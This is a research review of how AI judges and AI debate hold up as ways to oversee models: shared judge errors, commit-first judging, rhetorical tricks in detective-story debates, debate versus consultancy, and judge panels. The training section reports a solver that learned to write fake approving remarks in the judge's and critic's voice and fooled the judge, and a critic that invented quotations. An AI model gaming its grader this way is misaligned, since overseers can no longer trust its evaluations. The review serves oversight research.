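Models from different companies, and even of different kinds, make many of the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary AI judges with Jev, a model that returns only probabilities, with no written reasoning. The test used 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion, each with a human verdict. Where Jev was most confidently wrong, the ordinary judges gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time. If the errors had been independent, the verdicts would have matched 50.3% of the time.

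This pattern held whether the judges read the criteria one at a time or all together, and using more expensive models didn't change it. On HealthBench replies, the judges agreed with the majority of physicians 70% to 80% of the time.

The AI judges may not have been mistaken in every case counted as a shared error. On most of the tests that used graded scales, they gave lower marks than people did, perhaps because the human raters followed conventions that weren't in the criteria. Either way, a panel of AI judges would do little to help a developer who wants AI scores to match human ones, because it would mostly repeat the difference.

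### Answering before reading

*Commit-first judging* is another method meant to reduce the influence of presentation. The judge solves the problem and commits to its own answer before seeing the one it has to mark. It accepts the submitted answer only if the two match.

The order in which an AI judge works seems to matter a great deal. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) cites an earlier experiment by Zhou, in which a judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when it reasoned step by step with the answer already in view, but only 1.2% when it committed to its own answer first. Gozel examined 24 ready-made judge set-ups from popular evaluation software and found that none had the judge commit first, while nine used the step-by-step method that had failed in Zhou's experiment.

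Gozel then tested commit-first judging on small programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote programs in batches of eight, and the two highest-scoring programs in each batch served as examples for the next. Half of each score came from tests and half from an AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Gozel used separate hidden tests, which did not affect selection, to check whether each program was correct. The table gives the number of programs, out of 96, that scored at least 0.8 out of 1 but failed the hidden tests. Gozel ran each experiment twice.

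| Task | Usual judging | Commit-first judging |
|---|---|---|
| Merging ranges of numbers that overlap or touch | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Reading lengths of time from text | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

On the first task, the usual judge gave a perfect score to a program that merged the ranges 1 to 2 and 3 to 4, although they don't touch. It singled out the faulty line for praise. With commit-first judging, the judge had its own correct program for comparison, and the problem disappeared.

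On the task with lengths of time, the judge's program was wrong because it accepted badly formed text. Programs with the same fault matched it and were rewarded. In one run, the final batch had an average score of 0.99 but got only 0.667 on the hidden tests, the same as the judge's program.

Gozel suggests testing in advance whether the judge can do the task, by having it solve the problem several times and checking the results. This cost pennies. Neither of the two judges tested this way solved the task involving lengths of time. A more powerful judge is not always safer. Opus 4.8 solved the range task only once in three attempts, whereas the smaller and cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it every time. Haiku was also much harder to fool under the usual method, with only 4 wrong programs out of 96.

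The perfect result on the range task may also be partly luck. A judge that finds the right answer once in three attempts could easily have committed to a wrong one. The experiment covered only four tasks, and on two of them the programs were correct from the start, so the judge had no errors to miss.

For the medical test, a commit-first judge that worked out 9% would reject the polished answer. A judge that made the usual mistake would commit to 99%, accept the polished answer and reject the plain one. The method also needs an answer short enough to match. Two good replies about neck pain may have hardly a sentence in common, so a judge that wrote one first would still need a way to decide whether the other was as good.

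## An experiment that planted rhetorical tricks in AI debates

AI debate is meant to help a judge who can't work out the answer to a question alone, because each debater is supposed to point out what the judge would miss in the other's argument. Liu and colleagues tested whether rhetoric can still sway the judge. They had an AI model write debates about detective stories with known culprits, and planted a rhetorical trick on one side of most debates.

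### Four mysteries and 68 debates

In one of the four stories, a wealthy hostess leaves a diamond necklace on her bed, and it disappears during a dinner party. The thief is Fiona, whose pointed heels leave dents in the thick carpet. Another guest, Colonel Barrow, looks suspicious because his coat has large pockets, but the hostess had hung it in a closet when he arrived.

In each debate, one side accused the culprit and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of a puzzle website had found most suspicious. The human judges saw the debate but not the story, so they depended on the debaters for the facts. Each debate had three stages, and each side spoke once per stage.

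1. Each side recounts the facts, stressing the ones that help its case, without accusing anyone.
2. Each side accuses its suspect and explains the evidence.
3. Each side answers the other's accusation.

The debaters could interpret the evidence differently but could not invent any.

Suppose a debater would normally say, "The colonel went to the restroom, from which he could see the necklace, so he had a chance to take it." The table shows how each of the four manipulations might change this sentence. The examples are invented but follow the experiment's definitions.

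| Manipulation | What the debater does | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Makes one early fact the reference point and keeps returning to it | "The question is whether anything outweighs the colonel's trip to the restroom. The heel marks don't." |
| Fallacy | Uses one of seven kinds of bad reasoning, such as a hasty generalisation | "He came to a smart party in a baggy suit. A man who ignores one rule ignores them all." |
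| Jargon | Describes ordinary facts in technical or legal language | "His restroom visit constitutes a proximate-access event of high probative value." |
| Verbosity | Adds a second reason and the facts behind it | "In addition, his large pockets gave him somewhere to hide it." |

The longer speech in this experiment contains another argument, and a sensible judge might give it some weight. Verbosity is therefore hardly a trick here, unlike in the padded peer reviews, where researchers added length but no new content.

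For each story, the researchers applied each manipulation to the truthful side in two debates and to the false side in two more. They also included one debate per story without any manipulation, for a total of 68 debates. Using each trick on both sides separates the effect of rhetoric from the effect of being right, because a trick that works equally well for both sides changes verdicts without making them more accurate.

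### A shift of 8.6 points

Four hundred people recruited online each judged one debate and earned a 50-cent bonus if they chose the side that accused the real culprit. The researchers excluded 31, nearly all for reading implausibly fast. Of the 369 who remained, 297 had judged a manipulated debate and 72 a plain one.

To measure the effect, Liu and colleagues fitted the formula

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *α* + *βX*,

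where *P* is the chance that a judge chooses the side that speaks first. *X* is 1 if that side used the trick, −1 if the other side did and 0 if neither did. The best fit was *α* = 0.448 and *β* = 0.366. The first speaker's chance of winning is then 69.3% with the trick on its own side and 52.0% with the trick on the other side. Half of this difference, 8.6 percentage points, is the average shift towards the manipulated side. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9 to 14.2.

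A rough estimate from the published counts is that judges were right about 60% of the time when the truthful side used the trick and about 43% of the time when the false side did.

| Manipulation | Shift towards the manipulated side (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacy | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

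None of the four effects is statistically significant on its own, because only about 75 people judged each kind of manipulated debate. The differences between the effects could easily be due to chance. Verbosity has the largest estimated effect, but the other three average 7.8 points, so the overall shift doesn't seem to come only from the extra reason.

### Speaking first

Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the plain debates, the gap was wider, at 75% against 32%. If speaking order caused this, it affected judges' accuracy more than any of the tricks did.

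However, the researchers never reversed the speaking order within a story. The truthful side always spoke first in the debates about the necklace and a missing quarterback, and always second in those about a stolen briefcase and a school trophy. The design therefore confounds the effect of order with differences between the stories, though Liu and colleagues write that it avoids confounding. The gap in accuracy could also arise if the second pair of stories was harder to judge. Among judges who explained their decisions, accuracy ranged from 72% for the quarterback to 29% for the briefcase.

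Difficulty may not be the whole explanation. On the puzzle website, each pair includes one story in which readers overwhelmingly blamed the culprit and one that divided them more. Six AI judges also read the four plain debates, and gave 8 correct verdicts out of 12 when the truthful side spoke second and 5 out of 12 when it spoke first. This evidence is weak, because the website's readers saw the full stories and there were only 12 verdicts for each order. A better test would be to swap the order of the speeches in the same debates, which should be easy because the debaters follow a script and don't refer to each other's wording.

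The direction of the effect is also uncertain. At the university tournament where lay and expert judges ranked the same teams, both groups tended to favour the team that spoke last.

The tricks may have helped only the second speaker. In plain debates, 71% of judges chose the first speaker, compared with 67% when that speaker used a trick. The second speaker was chosen by 29% of judges in plain debates and by 50% when that speaker used a trick. Plain debates had only 72 judges, so some of this pattern could be chance.

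### Noticing the trick

After giving their verdicts, the judges said whether they had noticed any biased arguing. Of those who had read a manipulated debate, 55% said they had, compared with 49% of those who had read a plain one. Only 30% identified the manipulated side, and 11% identified the kind of manipulation.

Judges who identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for judges who did not. Recognising a trick may lead people to discount it. But the judges answered the question after they had decided, and someone who has just rejected a side may be more willing to call it biased.

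Identifying the manipulated side didn't make judges more accurate. Judges who identified it were right 52% of the time, and those who didn't were right 51% of the time. Half of the tricks were on the truthful side, so a judge who distrusted arguments containing them would reject true accusations as well as false ones. Penalising rhetoric improves verdicts only if dishonest debaters use more of it than honest ones.

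Judges who said they were familiar with the kind of bias in their debate were just as likely as other judges to choose the manipulated side. Judges who gave the highest confidence ratings were right less than half the time.

Judges whose written explanations relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time (43 of 56), compared with 46% for the rest, but almost all of this gap comes from the necklace story. In that story, 29 of the 34 judges who cited physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. In the quarterback debates, judges who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the others. Only three explanations from the remaining two stories cited physical evidence.

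How the researchers categorized evidence also matters. Many judges who wrongly accused the colonel mentioned his large pockets, which the researchers generally counted as evidence of opportunity. But pockets are physical too, like a heel mark, so a judge told to "focus on physical evidence" might still have accused him. Judges who cited physical evidence chose the manipulated side 69% of the time, so citing it didn't protect them from the tricks.

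### The fallacies that passed a debate rubric

Before any human judge read the debates, an AI judge scored both sides with a rubric adapted from Public Forum, an American school debate format. The judge gave each side 1 to 5 points on each of six criteria: clarity, organisation, evidence, argumentation, responsiveness and conduct. Both sides had to score at least 27 out of 30, which counts as "excellent" on the rubric.

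All 68 debates in the experiment met this standard, including 16 with planted fallacies, even though the criterion for argumentation mentions logic. Some of those 16 may have passed because the marks are added together. A side with full marks on the other five criteria could get 2 out of 5 for argumentation and still reach 27. Requiring a good mark for argumentation would prevent this, but only if the AI judge recognised the fallacy.

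Other tricks could raise a debater's score. The clarity criterion includes a confident tone. The argumentation criterion includes weighing the two sides' points against each other, which a debater who uses anchoring appears to do. The second reason in a verbose speech looks like better support.

The rubric scores also didn't show which side was right. In every debate, the side that accused an innocent person scored at least 27, so its total was never more than 3 points below its opponent's. Such close scores are reasonable in a school tournament, where students must argue whichever side they are given. But a developer who used these totals to train an AI system would reward it almost as much for a false accusation as for a true one.

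Liu and colleagues had the model rewrite each rejected debate, using the judge's feedback, until it passed, so the passes don't show how often fallacies get past an AI judge. Even if the judge rejected a fallacious debate nine times out of ten, 20 independent attempts would produce at least one pass 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰).

Still, a model in training gets many attempts and a lot of feedback. If a grader using a general debate rubric eventually accepted a well-presented fallacy, the model would learn to write more fallacies. The rubric may be good enough for comparing students, who get one attempt and see their marks only afterwards.

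### Is debate "compromised"?

The paper's title, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, goes further than its evidence. The experiment shows that presentation can change human verdicts even when both sides have a turn to speak, but not that debate fails as a way to supervise AI systems.

The researchers kept a manipulated debate only if at least one of six AI judges switched to the manipulated side and none switched away from it. In one debate about the school trophy, five of the six judged the plain version correctly, but all six believed the side accusing an innocent wrestler when it used jargon. Without this selection, the tricks would probably have shifted human verdicts by less than 8.6 points. But a system trained to win debates would also keep whatever worked on its judge, so the selection is more realistic than it sounds.

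A more serious problem is that the opponent never answered the trick. To make a manipulated debate, the AI model rewrote only the manipulated side's accusation and reply, and left the other side's speeches as they were in the plain debate. The opponent therefore couldn't object that a baggy suit doesn't make a man a thief, and AI debate depends on opponents making this kind of objection.

The scripts also gave both sides the same number of reasons. An AI model with access to the solution chose the strongest evidence for and against each suspect. Balancing the sides this way is a sensible way to isolate the effect of a trick, but it removes much of the advantage the truthful side might otherwise have.

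It may also explain the most discouraging result, which is that judges were right in only 37 of the 72 plain debates, or 51%. That is about as good as chance, so there was little accuracy for the tricks to reduce.

The experiment also did not compare debate with consultancy, where the judge hears from a lone adviser. If a trick shifted verdicts by 20 points in consultancy, a shift of 8.6 points in debate would be a success for debate.

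No human judge had a rubric. The practice round included some advice on comparing evidence and reasoning, but in the main debate judges just chose a side. The experiment therefore can't show whether scoring criteria would have protected them from the rhetorical tricks.

### Checklists for courtroom judges

Liu and colleagues suggest that judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before choosing a winner. They write that similar measures have made decisions more consistent among courtroom judges, and cite Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich's *Blinking on the Bench* (2007). That article recommends checklists for judges, but its evidence for them comes from medicine. In one study it cites, a computerised reminder system reduced unsafe plans for diagnosing patients from 45% to 33%.

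The article's own experiments show why judges might need help. In one, federal magistrate judges considered a problem with the same structure as the medical test. A barrel falls from a warehouse and injures a passer-by. Workers secure one barrel in 1,000 negligently, and those barrels break loose 90% of the time. Properly secured barrels break loose 1% of the time. How likely is it that negligence caused the accident?

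The answer is 8.3%. About 40% of the judges chose the correct range, 0 to 25%, but roughly as many chose 76 to 100%, apparently because they made the same mistake that appears in the polished medical answer.

A checklist item on whether the logic was valid would probably not have helped these judges, because the wrong inference already seemed valid to them. The question "How often are workers negligent in the first place?" might have helped, but whoever writes such a question has to know where the mistake is likely to occur.

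Anchoring also affected judges. Guthrie and colleagues told judges about a road accident in which a schoolteacher lost an arm, and asked how much compensation they would award. The median award was $700,000 among judges told only that the teacher wanted a significant payment, and $1 million among those told that the teacher's lawyer had demanded $10 million. A checklist could remind judges to consider the injuries before the demand, but they would still have to disregard a number they had already seen.

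One of Guthrie and colleagues' findings indirectly supports detailed rules. People usually think an outcome was more predictable once they know it. Yet when judges decided whether the police had sufficient grounds to search a car, knowing that the search had uncovered drugs and a murder weapon made no significant difference. Of the judges who knew, 28% thought the grounds sufficient, compared with 24% of those who didn't know. The researchers suggest that the complicated law on searches made the judges think more carefully. They didn't compare simple and complicated rules for the same case, so other explanations are possible.

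They also warn that checklists can go wrong. Items may overlap, so that one fact counts twice, and weighing the items still requires intuition. Judges may base their decision on a few items and ignore the rest.

American family courts have tested a checklist on working judges. The "bench card", designed for the first hearing about a child who may have to leave home, lists topics to discuss and asks judges to examine their own assumptions about the family. According to CEBC's *Preliminary Protective Hearing Benchcard (PPH Benchcard)*, a summary from a clearinghouse for child-welfare research, early results showed that judges who used the card discussed the key topics more fully. They also placed more children with family members than they had before receiving it.

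The improvement in placements didn't last. Gonzalez and Summers (2014), in *Assessing the Long-Term Effects of Courts Catalyzing Change Preliminary Protective Hearing Benchcard*, followed cases in Los Angeles and Portland until most had closed. Some judges, chosen at random, had used the card, and the others had not. The card had "minimal impact" on later placements and on how cases ended. New court petitions followed in 16% of the cases where judges had used the card and 5% of the others, though the groups had only 89 and 80 cases.

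The study isn't a decisive test of checklists, because the card was for the first hearing only and Gonzalez and Summers think judges may not have used it consistently. There is also no known right answer about where a child should live, so the study can't show whether the card made decisions more accurate. But it does show that fuller discussion doesn't necessarily lead to different decisions in the long run.

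Detective debates do have an answer key, so they would be better for testing a checklist, but the experiment would have to be much larger. If a checklist halved the shift of 8.6 points, researchers would need about 2,600 judges with the checklist and 2,600 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This is a rough estimate based on the width of the confidence interval. At the original rate of up to $5 per person, the judges would cost up to about $26,000.

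## Debates, single advisers and panels of judges

The opponents in the mystery debates never answered the planted tricks. Researchers have compared debate with consultancy, which has a single adviser, to find out whether an opponent who does answer such tricks protects a judge who can't check the matter alone. An opponent seems to help mainly by showing the judge something the judge can verify.

### Debates about a story the judge hasn't read

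The first results came in 2022, when Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested one-turn and two-turn debates between people on questions about a long text. Neither format significantly improved judges' accuracy, according to Kenton and colleagues.

Michael and colleagues allowed longer debates and got a better result. Their questions were about science fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't. Most of the participants were students on New York University's debate team. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (*p* = .04). The debates were also shorter than the consultancies, averaging 2.7 rounds rather than 4.

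Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 quoted from the story. The software highlighted genuine quotations in yellow, so judges could spot invented ones, though debaters could still quote selectively. Consultants showed their judges more of the story than debaters did (5.8% against 3.5%), yet their judges did worse. In 52% of the mistaken consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, whereas in a debate the opponent has a reason to quote that evidence.

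Rhetoric seems to have caused few of the judges' errors. Michael and colleagues blamed it for about 2 of the 24 mistaken debate verdicts, and other superficial behaviour for about 3. More often, the honest debater hadn't used important evidence (11 cases) or the judge had missed a clear argument (9). But the researchers sorted the errors themselves, and a transcript may not show that a judge liked a confident tone.

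When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right 78% of the time in debates and 80% in consultancies. As a consultant, GPT-4 was less convincing when it defended the wrong answer. Judges were right 87% of the time in those cases and 74% when it defended the right answer. When human consultants defended the wrong answer, judges were right only 60% of the time. The humans, who argued better, therefore made judges less accurate in consultancies and, if anything, more accurate in debates. This is encouraging for debates between today's much stronger models, although it compares only one old model with one group of students.

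In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues again used AI debaters and had software check their quotations against the text. They also ran each debate with the answers in the opposite order, a step missing from the mystery experiment. Debate helped both human and AI judges, and making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy further. One plausible reason is that the side with the true answer could find better quotations, so skill helped that side more.

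These judges lacked facts that the debaters could supply. In a 2024 study, Zachary Kenton and others gave AI judges all the material, in subjects such as mathematics and coding. Debate then had a smaller advantage over consultancy and didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. It could even reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, take the contrast as a sign that some of the earlier gains came from debaters finding evidence for the judge, not from better checking of arguments.

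### Judges who start with the wrong belief

The judges of the science fiction stories had no opinion to defend. Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025) used claims about COVID-19 and climate change, on which many people do have opinions, and compared judges who held mainstream views with judges who were sceptical. Debate helped in that study too. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used less familiar subjects, such as mirror-image molecules and supersonic aircraft, so that judges would have weaker beliefs and about half would start out wrong.

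For example, a judge might have to decide whether the United States in the 1970s banned supersonic passenger flights, which limited an existing market, or supported research into such flights and gave up because they weren't viable. A judge who thinks nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will tend to choose the second answer, which is false.

The judges, recruited online, chose a statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, or questioned a single copy acting as consultant, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, which left little room for padding. The debaters wrote at the same time in each round, and the researchers swapped the order of their arguments.

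Carro and colleagues analysed 507 human judgments from five experiments. The table shows the three in which judges decided alone. In the last of those three, judges read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a related one.

| Format | Judges | Right before | Right after | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 → 68 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 → 73 |
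| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53 → 57 |

The judges who changed their minds are more informative than the totals. In the debates, 19 of the 54 judges who started wrong switched to the right statement, and only 4 of the 38 who started right switched to the wrong one. In the consultancies, 16 of 39 switched to the right statement and 18 of 41 to the wrong one. The consultant moved judges away from the truth about as often as towards it, and raised their confidence more than the debates did.

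### What 92 judges can show

Carro and colleagues used a test that excludes judges who kept the same answer. If debate had no tendency to help, each of the 23 judges who switched would be as likely to switch one way as the other, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 19 to 4 would be about 0.3%. The published figure, corrected for the study's many tests, is *p* = .028.

So debate probably did help these judges, but the 16-point gain may overstate how much. The group started below 50%, perhaps because the false statements were designed to sound plausible, and its final 57.6% is not reliably better than chance. Participants in the two group-discussion experiments also read a debate and answered again before any discussion, and their accuracy rose by 11.0 and 3.8 points. When all three experiments are pooled, the accuracy of the 324 judges rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, or about 10 points.

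The comparison with consultancy is weaker still. The two groups' final accuracies differ by 8.9 points. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time. Researchers would need about 500 judges in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference.

Among judges who started with the wrong general belief, accuracy rose from 20% to 44% after they read both sides of the debate, so most were still wrong. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and didn't have experts verify them. One general statement they count as true, that 3D printing has enabled people to fabricate human organs, is arguable.

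### Weighting votes by confidence

A panel can also weight each judge's vote by the judge's stated confidence, which is called *confidence-weighted voting*. Suppose two judges choose the false statement with confidence 40 and 45, and a third chooses the true one with confidence 95. The false statement wins a simple majority, but the true one wins the weighted vote by 95 to 85.

Carro and colleagues sorted 216 people into 72 groups of three, whose members had read the same debate but never met. Weighted voting gave the right answer for 45.8% of the groups before the debate and 65.3% after it, the highest result in the human experiments. The accuracy of simple majority voting rose from 43.1% to 62.5%.

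The difference between 65.3% and 62.5% is only two groups out of 72, so it doesn't show that weighting works better. Even the advantage of voting is small. In an overlapping set of judges, individuals were right 61.3% of the time after the debate. If three such judges made independent errors, their majority would be right

0.613³ + 3 × 0.613² × 0.387 = 67%

of the time. The actual 62.5% could be lower by chance, or because people who read the same debate tend to make the same mistake. These groups also reuse the judgments from the other experiments, so they don't independently confirm that debate helps.

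There is a good theoretical reason for weighting, though. If judges err independently and judge *i* is right with probability *p*ᵢ, the best weight for that judge's vote is

ln(*p*ᵢ / (1 − *p*ᵢ)).

A judge who is right 60% of the time gets a weight of 0.41, and one who is right 90% of the time gets 2.20. The second judge should outvote two of the first kind, but would lose to them if the weights were 90, 60 and 60. Organisers don't know these probabilities, and judges' stated confidence is a rough substitute. In the debate and discussion experiments, judges who gave a confidence of at least 85 were right 75% of the time.

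Michael and colleagues had tried to make stated confidence more honest by scoring their judges. A judge who gave the correct answer a probability of *p*, and had asked for *t* extra rounds, scored

log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*.

A judge who assigns the correct answer a probability of 90% after two extra rounds scores −0.25. Assigning it 1% scores −6.6 before any deduction for extra rounds, so overstating confidence risks a large penalty. Over many debates, judges score best by reporting what they really believe. Even so, when they were at least 95% confident in a debate, they were right only 88% of the time.

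Weighting judges' votes by confidence helps only if more confident judges are more accurate. Consultancy raised confidence by 16 points while accuracy fell slightly, so weighting those votes by confidence could easily give more influence to judges whom the consultant had misled. In the mystery debates, the most confident judges were right less than half the time. Before weighting votes this way, an organiser would have to test whether confidence rises with accuracy on questions with known answers.

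### Losing a correct minority

Discussion is an alternative to voting. In one experiment, groups of two to four judges who had read the same debate talked online for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another experiment, each person discussed the debate with two AI models assigned to opposite sides. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

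Discussion can do harm when the only judge who is right gives way. In the example of the weighted vote, the third judge was confident enough to outweigh the other two. If that judge had talked to them first and deferred to the majority, all three would have voted for the false statement, and no way of counting the votes could have produced the right answer. An organiser who saw only the final votes would also mistake the agreement for strong evidence.

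The human groups showed no clear sign of this, since about as many people switched to the right answer as to the wrong one. The evidence comes from AI panels in which Carro and colleagues instructed copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a true or a false general belief, then had them discuss each debate in groups of three. During the discussion, 25.1% of judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 8.2% of those in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the minority figure rose to 53.8%.

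Judges in the minority who had the true belief gave up the correct answer 25.8% of the time, while those who had the false belief adopted the correct answer only 17.7% of the time. Requiring a consensus lowered accuracy even on panels in which most judges had the true belief, from 92.6% to 81.9%.

Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels whose seven judges came from several models and had different invented backgrounds. In panels of seven copies of Claude, accuracy fell slightly after discussion, from 50.9% to 48.1%. Since the mixed panels varied both the models and the backgrounds, it's unclear which of these helped. The researchers didn't test voting with mixed panels, so a mixed panel that votes without discussion might do just as well.

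The World Schools rule that judges mark before they confer would also be an easy safeguard for people grading AI answers. The organiser can still let the graders discuss a case later, for example to find out why one of them disagreed.

### Debates with AI judges

AI judges benefited less from debate than people did. The table shows six models that received no instructions about what to believe.

| AI judge | Right before the debate | Right after |
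|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement and the decline for Gemma, a very small model, were statistically significant. The better models already answered most questions correctly, so a debate could correct few of their answers but could still lead them to change right answers to wrong ones. Newer models may respond differently.

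Carro and colleagues also gave the models a true or false general belief, to make them more like the human judges. Debate then pushed Claude Sonnet 4 further towards whichever belief it had received, raising its accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true belief and lowering it from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one. But Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2% with the false belief. However, an instruction to hold a belief isn't much like a person's real opinion, and in the same instruction the researchers told the models to change their minds if the debate gave them strong reasons.

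### Training against a judge who must ignore persuasion

In all these experiments, nobody trained the debaters on the judge's verdicts. Kenton and colleagues used verdicts from a weaker Gemini model to train a stronger one to solve competition mathematics problems. In the simpler version, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate version, it also saw an objection from a critic, which was the same model as the solver in a different role. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remainder.

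The judge's instructions amounted to a short rubric with one criterion, whether the final answer is correct. The judge had to "ignore persuasive language" and give no credit for clarity, confidence or effort. It could accept standard facts from an undergraduate mathematics degree, but it had to reject a solution that relied on an advanced theorem, a paper or a blog post without proving the result. The instructions warned that the solver might cite results that don't exist.

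The rule against unproved results is stricter than the evidence rules in American school debate, which allow a genuine quotation from a mistaken source. Under this rule, even a real theorem doesn't count unless the solver proves it. This removes an easy way to impress a judge who can't check a reference. But it also conflicts with the main criterion, because a correct answer must fail if it relies on a real theorem without proving it.

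Without a critic, these instructions protected the judge only briefly. The solver learned to use authoritative language and to write comments approving its own work in the voice of the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments.

In one problem from late in training, a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on a secretary's pile, in order, at various times of day, and the secretary always types the top letter. At lunch we know only that letter 8 has been typed, and we have to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The solver answered 2⁷ = 128, the number of ways letters 1 to 7 could each be typed or still waiting. It then made up remarks in which the critic found no flaws and the judge called the logic good. The real judge declared the reasoning sound.

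The solver had assumed that letter 9 would always come first in the afternoon. In fact the secretary may have typed it already, or it may arrive later, after some of the others are done. If *k* of the first seven letters are waiting, there are *k* + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and the correct total is

Σ C(7, *k*)(*k* + 2) = 704,

where *k* runs from 0 to 7 and C(7, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* letters are waiting. A critic would only have to ask what happens if letter 9 arrives late.

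### What the critic added

To track how well the judge was doing, Kenton and colleagues used the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to correctness. Like macro F1, the measure used for HealthBench's AI judge, it exposes a judge who approves nearly everything. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 68 of those and 25 of the 30 wrong ones. The judge is right 73% of the time, but the coefficient is only

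(68 × 5 − 25 × 2) / √(93 × 70 × 30 × 7) = 0.25.

Without a critic, the coefficient fell steadily during training, and the share of correct solutions peaked and then declined even as the judge's approval rose. With a critic, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak. That peak was 74.7%, against 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded only answers that matched the answer key. Avoiding the decline matters more than the modest gain in peak accuracy, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

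The critic needed a word limit. In early trials without one, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured longer objections. The judge's instructions were evidently not enough to make it disregard length. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped the critic from winning this way, although they may also have kept it from explaining subtle errors.

Instructions did not control the critic either. One version told it to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended on the solution losing. Late in training, it rarely conceded and behaved just like a critic told to argue against the solution. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution and put its claims in capital letters. Letting the solver reply to these objections made the weaker judge more reliable.

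Kenton and colleagues also tried to help the judge without using a critic, by showing it two solutions and asking it to pick the better one. Solvers learned to exploit this judge faster than a judge that saw only one solution. Any method that trains on side-by-side comparisons could have the same problem, although this was a preliminary experiment on mathematics problems.

The study doesn't isolate the effect of the judge's instructions, because judges in both versions had the same core rules in every run, including the one about persuasive language. The debate judge was also advised to consider both sides and to treat the critic's objections sceptically, so the two versions differ by slightly more than the presence of a critic. The results do show that the rule against persuasion didn't, by itself, stop the judge from failing as training went on, though the judge might have failed sooner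 without it.

Judging only the final answer also has drawbacks. A solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning gets full credit. And a judge who finds a flaw in the reasoning still has to work out whether the final answer is wrong, which can be much harder than spotting the flaw.

### When both debaters can be right

A critic who wins only if the judge rejects an answer has a reason to attack correct answers. Elasky and colleagues instead let their critic choose whether to agree with the proposed answer. The judge gave separate verdicts on the answer and on the critic's assessment, so both could be correct or both incorrect.

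They also made consultancy a fairer comparison. Michael and colleagues had assigned their consultants the wrong answer half the time, whereas these AI advisers defended their own answers. A real assistant is usually right more than half the time, so this version is closer to ordinary use.

The researchers tested five pairs of models, each with a stronger model as debater and a weaker one as judge, on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. Compared with consultancy, debate raised the macro F1 of the judges' verdicts by about 14 to 16 points for three pairs and made no significant difference for the other two.

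In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. One program was meant to build a tree, a branching structure of *n* points, whose branch sizes added up to a given total. The critic pointed out that the total must be at least 2*n* − 1, which is 5 for three points, but that the program would accept 3. The judge worked through a test case of its own and rejected the program. Without the critic, the judge had accepted the same program after trying only easy examples.

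In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges often repeated the critic's opinion instead of testing it. The judge gpt-oss-20B did some checking of its own in 82% of its correct consultancy verdicts but only 31% of its correct debate verdicts, apparently because hearing a second speaker led it to check less.

The critic's first assessment produced essentially all the benefit, so a developer could ask for one independent critique and skip the rebuttals. This doesn't contradict Kenton and colleagues' finding that a reply helped their weakened judge, because their critic had learned to bluff and this one was untrained.

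Elasky and colleagues tested four of the judge's instructions by removing them. These told the judge to work through an example, treat the author's defence as biased, reject a program only with a concrete failing case, and lean towards "correct" when in doubt. The table shows the effect on macro F1 for two judges of programming problems.

| Judge | Format | With the four instructions | Without them |
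|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Consultancy | 0.692 | 0.774 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Debate | 0.833 | 0.847 |
| gpt-oss-20B | Consultancy | 0.777 | 0.753 |
| gpt-oss-20B | Debate | 0.787 | 0.732 |

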